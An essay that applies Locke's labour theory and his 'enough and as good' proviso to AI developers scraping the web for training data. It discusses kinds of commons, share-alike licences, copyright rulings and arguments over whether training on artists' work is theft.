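# Locke's Proviso and Web-Scale Training Data: Does Scraping the Online Commons Leave "Enough and as Good"?

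## Locke's argument and what training on the web takes

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that the earth began as the common possession of humankind, and that people could come to own parts of it by working on them, without asking anyone's permission. He added that the worker's claim holds at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others", a clause philosophers call the proviso. It appears in chapter V of the *Second Treatise*, the second half of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689).

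Companies that build AI models now copy text from the public web in bulk and train models on it. It is hard to say whether the proviso limits what such a company, a developer, may take, because scraping leaves every page intact for the next reader or company to copy. Economists call texts non-rival because one person's use doesn't leave less for others, whereas acorns are rival because gathering them leaves fewer in the wood. By that measure the developer has taken nothing, yet it ends up with a valuable model that depends on those pages and that others can often use only on the developer's terms. Either copying the web trivially satisfies the proviso, or the developer has taken something other than the pages, and we then have to say what.

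### Chapter V, step by step

Locke starts from the claim that God gave the earth to mankind in common (§25), so he has to explain how one person can come to own any of it, even an apple. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, the best-known writers on natural law in the same century, had traced property to a spoken or tacit agreement. Locke wants to show how people could own parts of the common "without any express Compact of all the Commoners".

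Locke thinks there must be some way for common things to become private property, because otherwise nobody could benefit from them (§26). Fruit or venison has to belong to a person, so that nobody else has any right to it, before it can feed him. This is hard to deny for food, since two people cannot eat the same mouthful. His reliance on food matters later, because a reader can use a text without excluding anyone else from it.

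Locke makes his central argument in §27. He argues that every person owns their own person, to which nobody else has any right, and therefore owns the labour of their body and the work of their hands. Whoever takes a thing out of the state in which nature left it mixes their labour with it, which adds something that "excludes the common right of other men". Since that labour belongs to the labourer beyond question, nobody else can have a right to the thing it has joined. Locke adds the proviso in the same sentence. To appropriate something is to make what was open to all one's own, with a right to exclude others from it, and Locke holds that people do this by mixing their labour with it.

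Locke applies the idea to a man eating acorns that he picked up under an oak (§28). The nourishment is plainly his. Locke asks whether the acorns became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, carried them home or picked them up, and answers that if the first gathering did not make them his, nothing later could. Nor did the man need the consent of all mankind, because anyone who waited for that would starve. Locke makes the same point about water, which is everyone's while it is in the fountain but belongs to whoever draws it into a pitcher (§29). In both cases, ownership begins when somebody removes the thing. A program that copies web pages removes nothing, so that part of Locke's account has no counterpart on the web.

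Locke limits how much a person may gather (§31). Under this waste limit, a person may own only as much as he can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that "is more than his share, and belongs to others". Someone whose venison rotted before he could eat it had invaded his neighbour's share and was liable to punishment (§37). If the grass on a fenced plot rotted on the ground, anyone else could take the plot despite the fence (§38).

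A person can break either the waste limit or the proviso without breaking the other. The waste limit concerns what happens to the goods a person takes, and the proviso concerns what is left for others. Someone who lets one apple rot in a forest full of apple trees breaks the waste limit but leaves everyone else as well supplied as before. Someone who eats the last apple wastes nothing but breaks the proviso, because no apples are left for anyone else.

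Locke uses a river to explain what it means to leave enough (§33). If a man drinks from it, even taking "a good Draught", nobody else could think himself injured, because a whole river of the same water remains. Someone who leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". The drinker does remove some water, but Locke claims that the loss makes no difference to anyone, and he says the same of land where there is plenty of it.

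He also thinks that enclosing land can add to what others have (§37). He estimates that an acre of cultivated land yields ten times what an equally rich acre yields lying waste, and he calls this estimate very low. So a farmer who lives as well from ten acres as he could from a hundred wild ones may be said "to give ninety acres to Mankind". A developer could argue in the same way that a model built from common text gives back more than it takes. But the ninety acres go to mankind in general, and nothing guarantees that any of them reach the people who used to live off the ten. The developer's argument would have the same weakness.

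Locke's waste limit keeps holdings small only while wealth is perishable (§§46–50). A man who gathers a hundred bushels of apples owns them all, provided he uses them before they spoil. He may give some away, or trade plums that would rot in a week for nuts that keep for a year. He may then trade the nuts for a piece of metal because he likes its colour, and keep the metal all his life. None of this wrongs anyone, because the excess lies in things perishing unused, not in "the largeness of his Possession". Money is a lasting thing that people agree to accept in exchange for perishable ones. It gives a farmer a reason to work more land than his family needs, since he can sell the surplus and store the proceeds. Locke concludes that by accepting money, people tacitly consented to unequal holdings.

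The political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whose reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* summarises, held that the waste limit no longer restricts much once people use money. It hardly restricts digital goods even without money, because files do not rot and a developer can keep copied pages for ten years without their spoiling. Any limit on taking them must then come mostly from the proviso, if Locke meant it as a condition at all, which commentators dispute.

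Locke's argument concerned land and food. Later writers extended it to texts and inventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* lists Lockean arguments as one of three main justifications for intellectual property, along with arguments from personality and utility. *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property* (2012), an article in the *San Diego Law Review*, starts from the sentence in §27, including the proviso. In these arguments the labourer is usually the author or inventor, and the law excludes the copier. In web training, the developer copies first and then claims a labourer's title to the result. Little published work applies the proviso itself to training data. Most of the links between Locke and a web crawler are therefore extensions of arguments about land, patents and copyright, and Locke's authority does not settle whether they hold.

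### From web page to model

A crawler is a program that requests a web page much as a browser does, saves the response, and follows the links to more pages. The resulting collection of copies is called a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes a new one most months for anyone to download. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages and takes up 360 tebibytes uncompressed. That is about 185 kilobytes a page, much of it layout code.

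Developers use these public crawls and also run their own crawlers. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and material from the company's own crawler, GPTBot, with a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI states that it designed GPTBot not to bypass paywalls and to obey robots.txt, the file where a site's owner specifies which crawlers may fetch which pages. Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 for its model Claude Opus 5, and writes that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data".

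Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI describes the sites it crawled only by type, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-hosting services. The AI Accountability Lab's August 2026 review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The same group's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's document a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Any argument about what a particular developer took from a particular site therefore starts without that information.

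Much of a crawl is never used to train a model. Developers strip out the layout code, drop duplicates and discard pages that a classifier scores as poor. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Nemotron-CC* that the strict filters behind two well-known English datasets removed 90% of the data. They count this as a drawback, because a single training run can require 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). Discarding these pages destroys nothing, since the originals are still online, so it differs from the spoilage by which, under Locke's rule, a gatherer robs his neighbours.

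The text that survives the filters, together with text from other sources, makes up the training corpus. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an unusually exact figure in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) of more than 32 trillion tokens, comprising web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other material. Not all of this was scraped, and the company does not break down the total. OpenAI reports only that it used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form. Assuming the usual three English words to four tokens, a person reading at an ordinary pace for eight hours a day would need more than half a million years to read DeepSeek's corpus.

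During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and compares the prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to make the correct token slightly more probable. DeepSeek ran this process over 33 trillion tokens to set the 1.6 trillion weights of its larger model, V4-Pro. That is about twenty tokens per weight, too many for the weights to hold a full copy of the corpus, though models can reproduce some passages that appeared often in it. The developer then trains the model for a shorter period on question-and-answer pairs that its own staff or software prepared.

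The developer then decides who may use the weights. It can keep them on its own machines and charge for access. In September 2026 the trade publication Techzine reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 for input and $50 for output, prices usually quoted per million tokens. A developer can also give the weights away, as DeepSeek (2026) does under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them, while still offering access through its own service. A few developers also release the corpus. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, offers *Dolma 3 Pool*, a free collection of more than 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code.

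### What the developer might have taken

Three things in this process could count as a taking: copying the pages, keeping exclusive control of the model, and diverting readers and income from the sources. These do not always occur together. Common Crawl copies pages but trains no flagship model on them. DeepSeek has copies but has given up most of its control over the V4 weights, and people may still read its models' answers instead of the source pages.

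A developer who copies a text meets the proviso more easily than Locke's drinker, who removes some water. A crawler uses a little of a site's bandwidth, which is rival, but the text stays available in full. If copying were all that mattered, the proviso would hardly be an obstacle. But because the text stays available, any claim to own the copies is also weaker. Locke thought private ownership was necessary because food is useless to a person who cannot keep others off it. A developer can train on a text while others go on reading it, so Locke's reasoning in §26 does not justify exclusive ownership of the text. Locke did not draw that conclusion himself, since he was not considering such goods.

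Control of the model is different because here one party does shut others out. The weights are as non-rival as the pages, since a second company could run a copy without slowing the first. Only secrecy and contract make them exclusive. Still, it is not obvious that the developer took the model out of the common, since no model was there before the developer built it. A passage in Locke supports the developer (§34). A man who has equally good ground left to improve, but wants his neighbour's improved plot, wants "the benefit of another's Pains". The developer could likewise tell anyone who demands the weights that the pages are still there and they can train their own model. But this reply fails if people who try to gather web data after the first developers find the pages behind barriers, especially if the first developers' conduct caused those barriers.

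Readers and income are rival. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never open the page it drew on, and a subscription fee paid to one company is not available to another. Chapter V doesn't mention lost customers, and ordinary competition is a reason for caution about counting them, since on most views a baker whose better bread draws trade from the shop next door has wronged nobody. The web case differs in two ways. The developer made the competing product partly out of the pages that lose the visits, and a site that loses enough income may stop publishing, which would leave less in common for whoever comes next.

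## What kind of common the web is

The proviso applies when somebody takes a thing out of a common. If the thing already belongs to someone, leaving plenty like it does not justify taking it. Locke holds that nobody can take a field from the man who tilled and sowed it without injuring him (§32), however much empty land lies nearby. So the question of whether scraping leaves enough and as good applies only to the parts of a crawl that were common when the developer copied them. Locke also distinguished two sorts of common, with different rules for each.

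### The ocean and the parish

Most of chapter V concerns things that belong to nobody and that anyone may use. One of Locke's examples is the ocean, which he calls "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind" (§30). A fisherman owns what he catches there without needing the other fishermen's consent, and only the proviso and the waste limit protect them.

England also had village commons, where local people held rights to graze animals or cut turf. Locke writes that nobody may enclose any part of such land "without the consent of all his Fellow-Commoners" (§35), for two reasons. First, the land is "left common by Compact", meaning by the law of the land, and is the joint property of a country or a parish rather than of all mankind. Second, what remained after an enclosure "would not be as good to the rest of the Commoners", who could all use the whole common before. The proviso guards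 against this harm, which Locke thinks was absent when the world was nearly empty.

Yet in §28 Locke says of the same sort of common that the grass his horse has bitten, the turf his servant has cut and the ore he has dug all become his without anyone's consent. The two passages fit together if a commoner's right covers the produce but not the ground. A man with grazing rights can then let his horse eat without asking the other commoners, but he cannot fence the meadow. Locke also limits the example to places "where I have a right to them in common with others", so it does not justify a stranger grazing his horses there.

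Some volunteer projects on the web look more like the parish than the ocean. Wikipedia's editors release their text under the CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change it if they credit the editors and put any adapted version they publish under the same terms. If that licence counts as a compact, §35 bears on it directly. Everybody in the world has the turf-cutter's right, so copying an article needs no fresh permission. The editors have held back the power to fence, which here means turning their text into something that others may not freely copy. This reading extends Locke's argument to copyright licences, which he did not have in mind.

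Only one of Locke's two reasons, the compact, carries over easily. A crawl takes no articles away, so the whole stays as good to the editors as before, setting aside any later fall in contributions. A developer can admit that the web has its parish commons and still deny having harmed one. The editors therefore have to rest their complaint on the compact. They agreed to share their work on a condition, and they can object if someone uses the work without meeting it. They don't have to show that anybody is worse off, so their complaint can hold even where the proviso is satisfied.

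### Is it a common at all?

A sceptic could reply that "the online commons" is only a metaphor. Every page sits on a server that somebody owns or rents, most pages have an author, and a site's owner can take it down at any time. On this view, a developer who copies a million sites is dealing with their owners rather than using a common.

Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, points out in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that putting something online does not place it in the public domain. Copyright, data protection law and individual sites' terms of service each govern some of what a crawler finds, and they often overlap on one page.

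But the same essay describes two schools of research on commons, and neither supports dismissing the idea so quickly. One follows the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied defined groups that share a resource under their own rules and can exclude outsiders, much like Locke's parish. The other studies resources that anyone may use on equal terms, such as roads, public squares and the internet protocol. A road can be common in this sense even though a council owns it, so the ownership of the servers does not settle whether their contents are common. The sceptic is right about many pages and wrong about others, and the only way to tell which is to sort the crawled pages.

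Facts, ideas and language belong to nobody. The copyright scholar William Fisher includes them in his list of seven raw materials that authors work on, which Zemer takes up in *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean*. Copyright law leaves them free for everyone, so Locke would require only that the proviso be met. Some writers think that ideas satisfy it automatically. Zemer quotes one of them, Justin Hughes, who suspected that the condition "seems to hold true only in intellectual property", because ideas do not run out. Peter Drahos was less confident, because some ideas are gateways to others, and a person who owned one of those could leave everyone else without enough even if the total stock were infinite. A developer whose model learns English grammar or the boiling point of water does not own either.

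Works whose copyright has expired are also unowned, and again only the proviso applies. Which works belong to this group depends on copyright law, which changes. Saikia, in *The Changing Commons* (2025), traces the change in England from medieval scribes, who reworked one another's texts, to the copyright statute of 1709, which made the content of printed books proprietary. Saikia argues that the shape of the commons will decide whether developers may legitimately train on content without permission, and blames Locke for helping to justify enclosure. But Zemer recounts that Locke argued in a letter of the 1690s against renewing England's press-licensing law, and that he wanted any right in a book to end after a fixed time.

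Most of an ordinary crawl probably consists of works whose authors still hold rights, since copyright arises without registration. A news report or a personal blog post is not common in either of Locke's senses. Zemer observes that Locke applies the proviso to raw materials, not to the things people make from them. If an author's labour gives the same kind of title as a farmer's, Locke would require the author's consent for these works.

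Material under share-alike or open-source licences comes closest to common by compact, where the group's consent is what counts. Some licences give more of that consent in advance than others. The MIT License, which DeepSeek chose for V4, requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, even in closed products. The GNU General Public License (GPL) lets people redistribute a modified program only if they keep the new version open.

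Users' posts on platforms are harder to classify because the users wrote them but the platform controls access. Botero Arcila describes how Reddit, a large discussion site, changed its terms so that commercial developers who use its data interface need a separate agreement, most likely for a fee. Reddit's claim comes from its contract with users and its control of the servers. Locke would ask for the users' consent, and would then have to decide whether accepting the site's terms counts as consent.

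### Five pages about Faustus

Suppose a crawler saves five pages. They are the text of Christopher Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus*, the Wikipedia article about the play, a living illustrator's new drawing of Faustus and the devil, an open-source program that counts the words in each scene, and a Reddit user's answer to a student who asked why Faustus never repents.

Marlowe died in 1593, and nobody owns the play. A developer may copy it and would break the proviso only by preventing other people from accessing the text. If the page also includes a modern editor's footnotes, those are the editor's work, and copying them requires the editor's consent.

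The Wikipedia article combines facts that are common to everyone with wording that belongs to its editors. A developer who takes only the fact that a printer published the play in 1604 owes the editors nothing. The editors have let the world use their wording on their terms. Similarly, anyone may repeat the reading of Faustus in the student's Reddit answer, but the wording is the student's. A developer who pays Reddit for access has Reddit's agreement, and has the student's only if the student gave it by clicking through the terms. Locke might have accepted that as consent, since he thought people had consented to unequal wealth merely by using money.

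The illustrator has made no such agreement. Anyone is free to draw the legend, but the drawing is not part of any common, so it makes no difference that thousands of other pictures of Faustus remain. The program's status depends on its licence. Under the MIT License, the programmer has already agreed to almost anything a developer would want to do, and under the GPL the program's position is much like that of the encyclopedia article. The program's method of counting words is free to use under either licence.

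Training complicates this sorting. A developer can argue that the finished model mostly holds grammar, facts and general patterns, all of which were already common, and that it copied the protected wording only to get at them. An author can answer that the developer needed the wording itself, since otherwise it could have trained on a dictionary and a table of dates. The author's argument seems stronger for the copying stage, where the developer takes whole sentences. What the model keeps afterwards varies from page to page, and a passage it can recite is a much clearer case of taking the wording than one that only slightly changed a few weights.

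### What share-alike asks of a developer

The compact protects Wikipedia's editors only if its terms apply to training. Share-alike clauses, which programmers call copyleft, work through copyright, as Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) explain in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*. The rightsholder lets anyone copy and adapt the work, on condition that whoever shares an adapted version does so under the same licence. Everyone who receives that version gets it on the same terms. Someone who breaks the condition loses the permission and so infringes copyright. But if the law already allows a use without permission, the user doesn't need the licence, and its conditions don't apply.

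Creative Commons, the non-profit that writes the CC licences, gives developers two sets of advice. The cautious advice assumes that every licence condition applies. Developers would then credit their sources, perhaps by linking to the dataset, and any model or outputs they publicly shared that were based on share-alike material would carry the same licence as the originals. Creative Commons warns that this probably goes beyond what the law requires. According to its legal analysis, the credit and share-alike conditions apply only where the use needs copyright permission and somebody publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it.

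The share-alike requirement falls harder on the more open developer. A company that only sells its model's answers has not shared the model, so share-alike would not apply to the weights, though it might apply to some of the answers. DeepSeek did share its weights, and on the cautious reading the MIT License was the wrong license for them if share-alike text went into the training. Locke's worry in §35 was about enclosure, which would apply to the closed model first.

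European law removes much of the need for permission. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a 2019 EU directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer. Everyone else may do so too, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. These exceptions take precedence over the licence, so a developer that relies on them can use Wikipedia without accepting share-alike.

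Szkalej and Senftleben see two options for people who publish under these licences. They can accept that the exceptions override the licences, which leaves developers free to train on the material and gives share-alike little effect on AI. Or they can reserve their rights and let a developer train on the material if it releases the trained model on share-alike terms, or passes the same terms on to whoever uses the output. The second option is closer to Locke's parish, because the commoners would consent to an enclosure on conditions they had set.

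Luth's objection to it could also have come from §35. Wikipedia's editors keep the rights to what they write instead of transferring them to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site. The directive lets only the rightsholder reserve a work, so it is unclear who could reserve an article written by hundreds of people. Locke required the consent of all the commoners, which a parish could perhaps obtain but an encyclopedia with often anonymous editors around the world could not. If nobody can reserve the articles, the rule gives little protection to either side.

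Open-source code raises a similar difficulty. Its licences mostly attach duties to distributing software, while training happens inside a company. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) concludes that it is legally unsettled whether a model trained on GPL code falls under the GPL. The best-known lawsuit has not resolved the question either. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes code, because it reproduced parts of their programs without the credit their licences require. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the judge dismissed their claim under the US law against removing copyright information but let the claim for breach of the licences proceed. A federal appeals court heard the dispute in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit*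 (2026). The court is considering whether the law on copyright information covers only identical copies, so it could rule without deciding whether share-alike duties apply to a model trained on the code.

Courts elsewhere disagree about training itself. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the court treated a model that had memorised songs, and that ran on German servers, as an infringing copy in its own right. Herzog's *Recent Developments in IP Case Law on Generative AI* (2026) contrasts this with a Delhi High Court ruling in favour of training. The German view would help the editors if it spread. Under it, a developer who releases a model's weights also distributes any protected passages the model contains, so a licence on those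 passages could apply. But this would cover only memorised passages, and models memorise nothing from most pages.

Creative Commons has not tried to close the gap by rewriting its licences. Its *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026) accepts that their conditions often do not apply to training and sometimes might. Creative Commons says it is leaving the licences alone because they deal only with copyright and rule out restrictions beyond it, and because the people who use them disagree about whether anyone should control AI uses that copyright permits. Its *CC License Guidance* (September 2026) advises that a stricter licence may put off human readers without stopping AI, and that only keeping a work private guarantees that no AI will use it.

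Its alternative, CC Signals, began as a way for creators to state their preferences about AI. Contributors told the organisation that preferences without enforcement would change little, and it now plans a legal tool. After a meeting in Chicago in November 2026, Creative Commons expected to release an early test version at the start of 2027. So for now, the editors have a compact whose terms a developer can often lawfully ignore. Someone who thinks Locke's rule binds morally, whatever the statute permits, will still say the developer should have met those terms. But §35 makes that position awkward, because Locke identified the compact with "the Law of the Land", and in Europe the law of the land includes the exception.

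### Whether the drawing was ever only the illustrator's

Sorting the crawl put the Faustus drawing outside the common because one person made it. Zemer argues from Locke's own writings that no author makes anything alone. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke compares the mind at birth to white paper, on which experience writes everything. An author therefore works with ideas, stories and a language that came from other people. For Locke, labour gives a title to property, and Zemer counts those people's contributions as labour. On this view, the public labours alongside the author and has its own property right, which a "disproportionate" enclosure of shared culture would violate.

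Zemer admits that Locke never made room for collective labour in his account of property. Locke comes close in chapter V, where he insists that the labour in a loaf of bread includes that of the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough (§43). But he uses this to show how little of the loaf's value comes from nature, and never suggests that the woodcutter, who had presumably already been paid, owns part of the loaf.

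The step from influence to labour is doubtful. Locke's labourers do something to the thing they come to own, such as picking it up or taking it out of a fountain. The people who passed the Faustus legend down the centuries did nothing to this drawing and could not have known of it. Zemer answers that no work would exist without the public's contribution, so there is no need to measure it. But the fact that someone could not have made a thing without others does not show that those others own part of it. A farmer would have no crop without the people who taught him to plough, and Locke still gives the field to the farmer.

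Suppose Zemer is right all the same. Zemer was writing about copyright, but if the argument extends to training, a developer, as a member of the public, could claim some right to learn from the drawing. Yet its model depends on the work of vastly more people than any drawing does, so the public's share in the model would be correspondingly larger. A company that used the argument to gain access to the illustrator's work could hardly reject it when someone asked for access to the model's weights.

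No one could consent on the public's behalf, either. A parish has, in principle, a list of commoners, but the public is everyone, and Locke dismissed the idea of waiting for all mankind to agree. Of his rules, only the proviso could protect a share held by everyone, because a person can satisfy it without asking permission. The illustrator still has a claim, though. Zemer accepts that authors who combine old ideas into a new one have earned a right in what they express.

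## Whether authors' labour gives them a say over training

If labour gives authors the same kind of title as it gives farmers, the illustrator who drew Faustus and the devil has a right in the drawing. That right could cover only the drawing itself, so that nobody else may destroy it or claim to have made it. It could also cover copies, including the one a crawler saves, or extend to whatever a model learns from the copy, such as how illustrators tend to draw horns. A developer can easily concede the right to the drawing itself, because training leaves it untouched, so the dispute is about the copies and the learning.

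### Bread from stolen grain

Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that companies steal artists' labour when they train models on artists' work without permission. The paper is about image generators, which developers trained on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web. One common collection, LAION-5B, has nearly five billion pictures. Goetze thinks the conclusion also covers ChatGPT and any other system that developers built from people's work without asking them.

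Protesting artists use the word "theft" in several senses, and Goetze sets most of them aside. One open letter called image generators "the greatest art heist in history". Goetze says this is literally false, because a heist deprives the owner of the work and these artists still have theirs.

Plagiarism looks more promising, since a plagiarist can take credit for a work without taking the work itself. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, but Goetze notes that this is uncommon. A student who hands in a generated picture as their own has cheated, but the wrong is the deception, which disappears if the student explains how they made the picture. Users can also imitate a living artist's style. People found that they got better fantasy scenes from the image generator Stable Diffusion by adding the artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their requests, and he and others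 say that interest in their commissions has dropped. Goetze takes that harm seriously, but a defender of the generators could blame users who copy too closely, as novices do. Any such wrongs happen after training, and Goetze is looking for one in the training itself.

That leaves labour theft. Goetze does not mean Marx's version, in which the owner of a factory pays workers less than their work is worth, because artists own their tools and sell nothing to the developers. The idea comes from a digital artist's tweet, which compared training to sending robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. With Locke's theory behind it, the argument has five steps:

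1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
2. Someone who works on materials that anyone may use comes to own the result.
3. Artists work on "creative building-blocks" such as language, stories, ideas and techniques, which no one person can own, and on works in the public domain.
4. Artists therefore own the works they make.
5. Using those works to build a model without permission is like baking a cake with stolen grain. The baker did some work too, but that does not make the cake the baker's, who had no right to the grain.

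Anyone who accepts a Lockean case for intellectual property will probably accept the first four steps. (Goetze sets aside Robert Nozick's doubts about what it means to mix labour with a thing.) The fifth is harder to accept. A farmer whose grain is taken can't eat it or sell it, but the illustrator still has the drawing, and Goetze has already used that fact to dismiss the comparison with a heist. So if the use is wrong, something other than deprivation must make it wrong. If a stranger sleeps in an empty house and leaves everything as it was, for instance, the owner has lost nothing and still has a complaint. But the owner of a house can object to nearly any use of it, and few people think an illustrator has that much control over a drawing. Other people may look at it, criticise it, describe it to a friend or learn from it how to draw horns. The comparison with grain doesn't settle whether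 training is more like these uses or more like sleeping in the house.

### Either all art is theft or none is

Goetze sees this problem. Artists learn by studying one another's works, including works that others own, and the writer Austin Kleon's popular advice to them is to copy their heroes. If learning from a work without permission is theft, most art is theft, but if it is not, training does not seem to be theft either. Goetze tries to avoid this dilemma by finding moral differences between an artist who learns from other artists and a company that trains a model on their work.

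Goetze's argument rests mainly on consent. Goetze now holds that theft is wrong because it is disrespectful, since the thief uses a thing without its owner's consent, whether or not the owner loses it. Artists rarely ask each other's permission either, but Goetze attributes this to a shared understanding. People who post pictures expect others to take inspiration from them, and generally think that a good thing. Most did not know that companies were gathering the same pictures to train models, so Goetze argues that the companies should have asked. Goetze compares the people who posted pictures to users of social networks, who shared personal details to keep in touch with friends and then found that the networks were using those details to target advertisements.

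Authors' expectations about how their work will be used can change. Someone who posts a drawing in 2026 probably knows that crawlers will find it. A developer could say that the understanding now includes training, at least for new work, although the illustrator puts in just as much labour as before. Some authors are trying to prevent that understanding from taking hold. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding their use to train generative AI. These statements probably have no legal force, but they make it harder to claim that authors have tacitly agreed. A developer could still point to the majority of books without one, and treat silence as consent much as Locke treated the use of money.

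Goetze also points to the effects on artists, but thinks the proviso "does not apply directly" because one person's use of the building-blocks leaves them intact for everyone else. Goetze turns instead to the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society should distribute income, opportunity and the bases of self-respect equally unless an unequal distribution helps the worst off. Generators draw on so many works at once, and work so fast, that artists lose opportunities to earn a living while the benefits go to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Goetze thinks royalties would not fix this, because the artists would still lose the work.

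The appeal to Rawls leaves a gap in the argument that training is theft, because the injustice it describes doesn't depend on whose pictures the developer used. If a company trained a generator only on paintings whose copyright had expired, and it took just as many commissions from living artists, the injustice would be the same, but nobody would have stolen anything. Yet Goetze writes in a note that a different kind of generator, trained on a smaller collection of public-domain or licensed works, would avoid the ethical faults. Such a generator would avoid the theft, but it would avoid the lost commissions only if it were not good enough to compete. Whether lost income can breach the proviso is a separate question.

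Goetze's remaining point, about extraction, draws on Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the data industry. She describes a "conquest pattern" in which a powerful party takes a resource, declares a right to it and profits from it, to the ruin of the people it came from. She finds the pattern in the Spanish conquest of Central America and in Google's conduct on the web, and Goetze adds image generators. But this is conquest only if the resource belonged to those people, so the comparison relies on the ownership argument and can't replace it. Locke's theory also fits awkwardly with the comparison, because parts of it support taking land from indigenous peoples. Goetze acknowledges this and uses only the part that connects labour with property.

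Locke's theory therefore has a smaller role in Goetze's reply than in the original argument. It explains why the illustrator is the person the developer should ask, but not why a developer has to ask before training when an art student can study the drawing without asking. Goetze explains that difference by the expectations under which people shared their work, and those expectations also protect things that nobody laboured to make. The comparison with social networks shows this, since people have grounds to complain about what a network does with their date of birth although they did no work to produce it.

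### The weaver and the illustrator

Shoemaker (2024) takes the opposite view, that AI art is not analogous to theft. Shoemaker imagines a digital artist, David Davidson, whose fans have begun using an AI generator to make pictures in his style. One picture closely resembles a commission he has already spent hours on. Davidson could complain that he is losing business, that the company behind the generator is free-riding on his work, or that he can no longer control what pictures in his style depict or promote. Shoemaker asks whether any plausible moral basis for copyright supports these complaints.

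The objection that AI takes business from authors is the easiest to answer. Power looms made weavers' skills less valuable, and few people would argue that copyright should have protected the weavers. Shoemaker thinks the harm to artists is real, but sees no reason to protect them from it more than other workers.

The free-riding objection is harder to answer, because lawyers in Britain and the United States usually justify copyright as a way to let authors recover the cost of making useful works. Shoemaker responds by comparing copyright with patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It is hard to get, because the invention must be new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8% of American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 led to one. Copyright comes automatically with any original work and mainly restricts copying. A right to stop every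 profitable use of a picture would give artists the power of a patent over everything they draw. They would then need licences for the works that inspired them, and struggling artists would probably pay big media companies more than they received. A right that covered only AI training would avoid this, but Shoemaker finds it arbitrary. Its only purpose would be to shield one profession from a new technology, and the public probably gains more from cheap pictures than artists lose.

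The complaint about control fits better with Immanuel Kant's view that a book is its author speaking to the public, and that a pirate publisher therefore forces the author to speak. But training doesn't show the picture to any audience. A picture in Davidson's style doesn't speak for him unless somebody passes it off as his, which a human forger could also do.

Shoemaker's case also relies on the claim that a generator contains no copies. Shoemaker compares it to a journal that a visitor to the Louvre fills with general facts about the sculptures, such as their heights, materials and curves, and sells to a sculptor without copying any sculpture. But a developer, unlike the visitor, saves a copy of each picture before training on it. Shoemaker replies that this intermediate copying communicates nothing to anyone, which is a good answer to Kant but a poorer one to Locke, who cared about who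 may use the product of someone's labour. For the comparison to hold, some entries in the journal would also have to be exact replicas, like the songs in the GEMA case.

A larger difference between Shoemaker and Goetze is that Shoemaker tests the artists' complaints against the incentive theory of copyright and against Kant, while Goetze relies on neither. An artist who thinks labour creates ownership before any law exists can reply that Shoemaker has shown only what copyright is for. The point about patents still applies, though. A Lockean who gives the illustrator control over every use of the drawing has to explain why other illustrators may learn from it for free.

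### Freedom of thought and the rules of a gallery

Bozenhard's *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026) is a reply to James H. McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026). Bozenhard says the central challenge is to find a right that lets creators restrict AI training without restricting human learning. On Bozenhard's account, McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information and sees no clear difference in kind between how people and machines do it, so McIntyre looks for a difference elsewhere.

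One of McIntyre's two arguments supposes that creators have a broad right, like a patent. When a person learns from a work, their freedom of thought usually outweighs this right. An AI model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought, which leaves the creator's right in force. This avoids Goetze's dilemma because creators have the same right against everyone, and only people have freedom of thought to weigh against it. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that authorship gives anyone so broad a right.

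Even if it did, the people at companies who gather the training data need the defence, not the model. They have freedom of thought, and they could claim that the software is how they study the texts, much as a linguist might run a program over thousands of novels to trace the history of a word. The linguist does seem to be exercising freedom of thought. A company that trains a commercial model probably isn't, since hardly anyone there learns what the pages contain, but showing this would take a further argument about which uses of a machine count as a person's thinking.

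McIntyre prefers the other argument, which compares a website to an art gallery. A gallery owner can let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography, and a website's owner can likewise admit human readers but exclude crawlers that gather training data. This argument doesn't require anyone to own a style or a pattern, and people remain free to learn from whatever they see.

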